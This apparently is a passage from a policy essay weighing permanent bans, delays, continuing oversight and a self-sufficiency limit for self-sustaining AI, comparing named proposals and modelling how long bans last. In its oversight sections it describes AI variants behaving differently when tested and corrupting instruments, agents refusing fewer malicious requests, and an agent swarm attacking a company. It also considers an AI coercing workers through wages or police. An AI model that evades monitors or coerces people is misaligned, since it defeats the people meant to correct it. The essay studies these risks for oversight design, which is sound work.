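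Uncertainty about the theory that control always fails eventually supports a delay better than a permanent ban, because a delay would give researchers time to prove the theory, refute it, or measure how fast AI variants escape correction. To justify a permanent ban, a proof of the theory would also have to show that no future design could delay the failure long enough to be worth the risk.

Many people who want to stop AI development are really arguing for a long delay. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. He also warns that a pause could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should.

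### Which machines a ban would have to cover

The theory applies only to self-sustaining AI, so it gives no reason to ban a chatbot or a program that designs drugs. Petillo writes that people should stop progress towards superintelligence altogether if control is impossible, but he defines an AI as superintelligent only if it can maintain itself. His reasoning doesn't extend to a very capable AI that cannot maintain itself.

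The theory may not cover artificial life in general either. Petillo asked whether it would apply if companies bred biological creatures to do the work of advanced AI. He was told that it would apply little or not at all, because such creatures would need roughly the same conditions as people.

The argument could therefore support banning only the self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee debate. Such a ban would allow AI to do research, medicine and most office work, as long as machines could not run the whole supply chain, from mine to chip factory, without human labour. People would then still have a way to stop the system without its cooperation.

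This narrower ban makes the fourth premise much easier to defend. If human-maintained AI could deliver most of the new medicine, a ban on self-sufficiency would give up only the benefits of removing people from the supply chain, such as cheaper goods, less dangerous work and faster growth. Those benefits could be large, but they are a weaker reason to risk human extinction than a cure for ageing would be.

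Ellen wants development to stop well before full autonomy. A margin makes some sense, because no one may notice when the last human worker becomes unnecessary. But how wide it should be depends on how well people can observe the approach to self-sufficiency, not on how a machine would drift once it is self-sustaining.

### If the AI is dangerous from the first day

All of this assumes that the AI starts out safe. If it doesn't, the speed of drift hardly affects the decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the launch itself kills everyone. If drift adds a risk of one in a million a year, the total risk over the first century is about 50%. If the yearly risk from drift is a thousand times higher, the total is about 55%, and anyone who would refuse that gamble would almost certainly refuse the first one too.

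With a 1% launch risk, the same change in drift raises the total from about 1% to 10%, which could well change the decision. The timescale therefore matters most to people who are fairly confident that developers can give an AI the goals they intend. People who think developers can't do this already have a reason not to build, but it only justifies waiting until developers can. To justify refusing even after that, they would need the argument about drift.

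## What a permanent ban and continuing oversight would each have to sustain

A permanent ban on self-sustaining AI and continuing oversight of it would both have to bind people not yet born, so both depend on institutions that last. A ban must stop everyone, everywhere, from building it for as long as doing so remains dangerous. Oversight allows the technology, but people must monitor it, correct it and keep the power to stop it for as long as it runs.

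### Proposals, from forever to 14 days

Stop AI, a civil-resistance group that barricades the entrances of AI companies, asks governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. Under its proposal, governments would destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and would track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. They would first outlaw any neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly what GPT-4 needed. The limit would later fall to 10¹² operations, which a modern phone can perform in about a second. Taken literally, that limit would outlaw nearly every neural network in use. The group accepts that this could damage infrastructure, and considers even its collapse better than extinction.

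In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years and make a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly as AI that exceeds people across most domains. Both definitions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

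Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027 (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar bill in Britain.

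Other proposals include conditions for ending the ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It also requires "strong public buy-in" (quoted by the Marketing AI Institute).

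*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The rules would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

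*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three colleagues, proposes a plan whose first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The delay is meant to give governments time to build international oversight and scientists time to learn how to keep advanced AI under control.

The heads of AI companies have proposed much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes instead that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days.

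In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if companies kept it up. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown of many years with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days if six more generations of Claude followed once AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

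OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 2026, sets no period. The paper, whose authors include chief executive Sam Altman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

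| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | General-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above | Forever |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Forever |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Until development no longer carries catastrophic risk |
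| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | About 20 years |
| Lifland | AI research and development | Many years, under an international deal |
| OpenAI | AI above a movable limit | Until safeguards justify raising the limit |
| Amodei | The pace of AI development | An extra year or two |

None of these proposals appears to rest on an evolutionary argument, so refuting Landry and Ellen would not undercut the reasons given for them. MIRI's team worries about superintelligence with the wrong goals, about war and about misuse. Amodei's reasons are that AI is speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cites the same attack.

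OpenAI comes closest to Petillo's view that good initial goals are not enough. Altman and his co-authors warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. But they attribute this danger to a gap in understanding, which could exist from the first day without any selection.

Stop AI's reason is the only one here that would justify a permanent ban if it held. The group argues that nobody should build such an AI because no experiment can show that it will stay safe forever. It is right about experiments, but no dam or chemical plant could meet that standard either. The other reasons concern faults that people might one day fix, so they support a temporary ban better than a permanent one.

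### How long prohibitions last

A ban can end because a government repeals it, stops enforcing it or falls. If the combined chance of these is a constant 1% a year, the ban has an even chance of lasting about 69 years.

National constitutions are a useful comparison, since their drafters usually mean them to last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that constitutions written since 1789 have a median lifespan of about 19 years, and that only about a fifth last 50 years. A constant 3.6% chance of lapsing each year would produce the same median.

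| Chance of lapsing each year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6%, the rate for constitutions | 19 years | 3% | About one in 80 million |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 61% |
| 0.02% | 3,500 years | 98% | 90% |

The first row understates how long old institutions last, because constitutions that survive their early years tend to endure. The US Constitution has been in force for 237 years. A ban can also outlive the government that passed it, as when a new constitution keeps the old one's prohibition of slavery. Even so, a ban would have to hold for more than twice as long as the US Constitution has so far to last the 500 years Ellen has in mind.

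A worldwide ban also needs many governments to keep it at once. Suppose ten countries could each build a self-sustaining AI, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of abandoning the ban, independently of the others. The chance that at least one abandons it is then about 5% a year, and the ban has about an even chance of lasting 14 years. One country's departure would probably prompt others to leave, though they might instead force it back.

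Some weapons bans have lasted despite violations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, is still in force. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia ten years after signing it, and Iraq used gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s. The ban could survive these violations because the gas does not reproduce. If a single forbidden AI could spread until no one could remove it, a ban on AI would have to prevent even the first violation.

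Bans are also easiest to keep while nobody can do what they forbid. From 1979, ethics committees recommended that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and several countries made this law. For decades, embryos rarely survived in a dish for much more than a week, so the rule prevented little. In 2016 two laboratories kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the 14-day limit from its list of prohibited work and recommended case-by-case review instead. A ban on self-sustaining AI would be equally easy to keep today, and decades of compliance before anyone could build such an AI would be little evidence that the ban would hold afterwards.

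A ban may last longer if it can be revised, because those who want to change it don't have to break it. The 1991 protocol that bans mining in Antarctica has no end date, but from 2048 any of the countries that govern the continent can call a conference to review it. They cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force. The Statement on Superintelligence also makes lifting its proposed ban depend on a condition, scientific consensus, though nobody has said who would decide that scientists had reached one.

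### When the institution fails

A lapsed ban does not cause a disaster by itself, since someone still has to build the machine. If automating the mines, refineries and chip factories takes 15 years and a new government restores the ban after 10, the lapse does no lasting harm.

Oversight has a margin too, but it depends on how fast harmful variants spread. If the overseers disappear for ten years, people are safe only if these variants take longer than that to spread. In the earlier example, a variant with a 3% advantage takes nine years to reach half the population with weekly copying, and 2,300 years with a five-year hardware cycle. A ten-year lapse during a war or a revolution could therefore be safe if the danger lay in hardware, but perhaps not if it lay in software. Automatic safeguards might protect people during the lapse if they could work without human help.

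A ban has an advantage over oversight, because if a ban collapses, no dangerous machine is already running. But a strict ban stops people from studying the systems it forbids. If it lapsed after a century, companies might build self-sustaining AI with little more safety knowledge than they have now. MIRI's draft would keep existing AI available, so researchers could at least keep studying that.

Even a ban with a 1% chance of lapsing each year would postpone the machine by 100 years on average. If the machine would kill everyone within five years of starting, this delay would make the time people have left about 20 times as long. If drift would take 500 years, the same delay would add only a fifth. Most supporters of a ban fear the launch more than the drift, so a ban that eventually lapses could still achieve much of what they want.

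### Barnett's objection to an indefinite pause

In *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would need intrusive enforcement worldwide. If one country stopped, he reasoned, others could carry on, so every country would have to take part or be made to comply. Enforcement would also have to get stricter over time, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of building a given AI. Barnett was then a researcher at Epoch AI and later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work.

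Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 300 years on a single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so today only the owner of thousands of chips can do it. If better algorithms halved the number of operations needed every year, then after 20 years one such chip could train an equally capable model in under three hours. A regulator who began by inspecting large data centres would eventually have to account for individual chips.

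One reply is that a ban can slow the improvements too. If algorithms halved the requirement only once every ten years, the same chip would still need about 80 years at the end of the period. This is why MIRI's team would prohibit some research as well as large training runs. But a government that wants to stop improvements in algorithms has to watch what scientists write and discuss, which supports part of Barnett's point. The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in one server cabinet.

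Governments can control the supply of chips by restricting the factories that make them, which would be much less intrusive than inspecting everyone's computer. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only a handful of factories use them. Restricting those factories would work less well as older chips became sufficient to build the banned AI, and chips already sold would remain a problem until they wore out.

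Supporters can also accept the intrusion and argue that extinction is worse. That argument is strong for a few decades of inspection if the danger is near and probable. It is weaker over centuries, because an authority able to enforce the ban everywhere could become oppressive and hard to remove. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could last for millions of years, but their argument relies on AI to run it, so a permanent ban would rule out the best-known way to keep the ban in force.

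Barnett's objection is weakest against a ban limited to self-sustaining AI. Someone can train a model in a basement, but a machine that supplies its own chips and electricity needs mines, refineries and factories, which take years to build and are visible in satellite images.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Any policy that relies on correcting mistakes later faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow.

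Leaded petrol shows how long it can take to withdraw a harmful product. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors warned at once that it would poison people. By the time the evidence became overwhelming, decades later, engines and refineries all over the world had been built around it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Before anyone builds a self-sustaining AI, people have complete control over it but no measurements of how it drifts. They could measure this once it was running, but by then it would no longer need human labour.

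Collingridge recommended that societies choose technologies whose faults they can find quickly and correct cheaply, and that they keep alternatives available. He did not conclude that they should reject new technologies. In effect, he recommended continuing oversight, as long as the decision stays reversible.

### What oversight would need

To counter drift, overseers would first need a measurable sign of it. OpenAI proposes to base its limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and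 don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not detect drift, because a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better. The coding agents that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer malicious requests after three rounds of note-taking, although their weights had not changed. Overseers could detect this kind of change by running similar tests every month. They would have to vary the questions, because AI variants might evolve to behave differently when tested, as Ofria's digital organisms did. They could also measure air, water and temperature. A variant could not alter these by recognising a test, though it might corrupt the instruments.

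Detection must then come before the change is widespread. If inspectors can recognise the variant and examine 3,000 randomly chosen parts in every generation, they have a 95% chance of finding a carrier in each round once the variant's share reaches 0.1%. A variant with a 3% advantage needs another 230 generations to grow from that share to one half. That leaves more than four years to respond if copying is weekly, but less than ten days if it is hourly. A regulator who reviewed inspection reports every three months could respond in time in the first case but would be far too late in the second.

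Warnings help only if someone has the authority to act on them. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received all of that access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that the proposed tests and audits would force a reluctant company to do anything.

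Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports a deeper objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that regulating one model at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Official approval would then only make dangerous work look safe. If they are right, overseers have no measurable sign of danger, and giving them more authority wouldn't provide one. A limit fixed in advance, such as a cap on computing power, would work better in that case because inspectors would only have to check whether a company had exceeded it.

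Companies can pause AI development voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It now cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits.

Finally, people must still be able to switch the system off and replace it. The ability to replace it is easy to neglect. American hospitals test their emergency generators every month to find faults before a power cut. If AI ran a city's waterworks, the equivalent test would be to run them by hand for a day. A city that could no longer do this could not switch the AI off without disrupting its water supply.

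A worldwide self-sustaining AI could hardly meet this last requirement, because shutting it down peacefully would depend on its cooperation, which drift might erode. Continuing oversight is therefore much more credible before AI becomes self-sufficient than afterward.

### A limit at self-sufficiency

An intermediate policy would allow AI under continuing oversight but never let it become able to sustain itself. Two recent proposals contain part of this idea. Sanders and Casar would halt AI's capacity to replace humans in developing new AI, and Amodei opposes what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Both limits concern research and software, but an AI that designed its successors without help would still need people to mine copper and repair power lines.

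A rule about physical self-sufficiency could require that no AI-run system be able to keep its hardware and power supply going for more than a set number of months without human labour. Regulators would not have to keep people in every job, because one indispensable task that machines can't do is enough to stop a machine economy from sustaining itself. Making and servicing ASML's machines is an obvious candidate, because it takes thousands of specialists.

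Relying on a single task would be risky, since a machine might find a substitute, such as older chips that need less advanced equipment. Regulators could reserve several tasks that require different skills, but this would give less protection than it seems if one advance, such as a robot hand as good as a human one, made them all automatable at once.

Regulators could track how close the limit is by counting workers, as Cotra suggests, and also measure how long each side could manage without the other.

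| What to measure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How long machines keep working without people | Withdraw the staff from one plant at a time, under supervision | The time grows from one drill to the next |
| Human work in indispensable tasks | Site inspections and payroll records | A task needs no people at any plant |
| Spare parts that machines can reach | Inventories of chips, transformers and robot parts | Stocks would last long enough to automate the missing tasks |
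| How long people can manage without AI | Run waterworks, hospitals and farms with it switched off | Services fail sooner than they used to |

The first and last rows should be considered together, because people can stop a system by refusing to maintain it only if they can hold out longer than it can. If its data centres could run for three years on stored parts but cities would run out of clean water within a week without it, people would have to give in long before the machines failed. A regulator could therefore require that essential services be able to run without AI for longer than the AI could run without people. Drills at single plants would give only a rough estimate of how long those services could last, because a real shutdown would affect every plant at once.

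Keeping people in the supply chain also means that selection works against machines that harm them. This follows from Ellen's own reasoning. He argues that chip factories today can't become too harmful to people, because they depend on healthy workers and on a wider economy of living customers and suppliers. In a factory that needs its workers, a variant that poisons them also produces fewer successors. This protection would be weak if the machines needed only a few thousand people, who could live in sealed compounds while conditions outside got worse. The limit would therefore have to keep machines dependent on a large population that lives in the open.

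Commercial pressure against the limit would grow. When machines do 99.9% of the work, the remaining people become the slowest and most expensive part of every process, and an owner who replaces them gains an advantage over competitors. The limit could lapse like any other ban, and the arithmetic for ten countries applies to it too. But violating it would mean building automated mines and power stations, which inspectors could find during the years of construction. Governments could also reverse a violation by putting people back to work while enough of them still had the skills.

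Human labour is a check on an AI only if workers are free to withhold it. An AI that controlled their wages, news or police might keep them working even if it were not self-sufficient. Inspectors who measured only the machines would miss this, so overseers would also need to monitor who employs the essential workers and whether those workers could strike.
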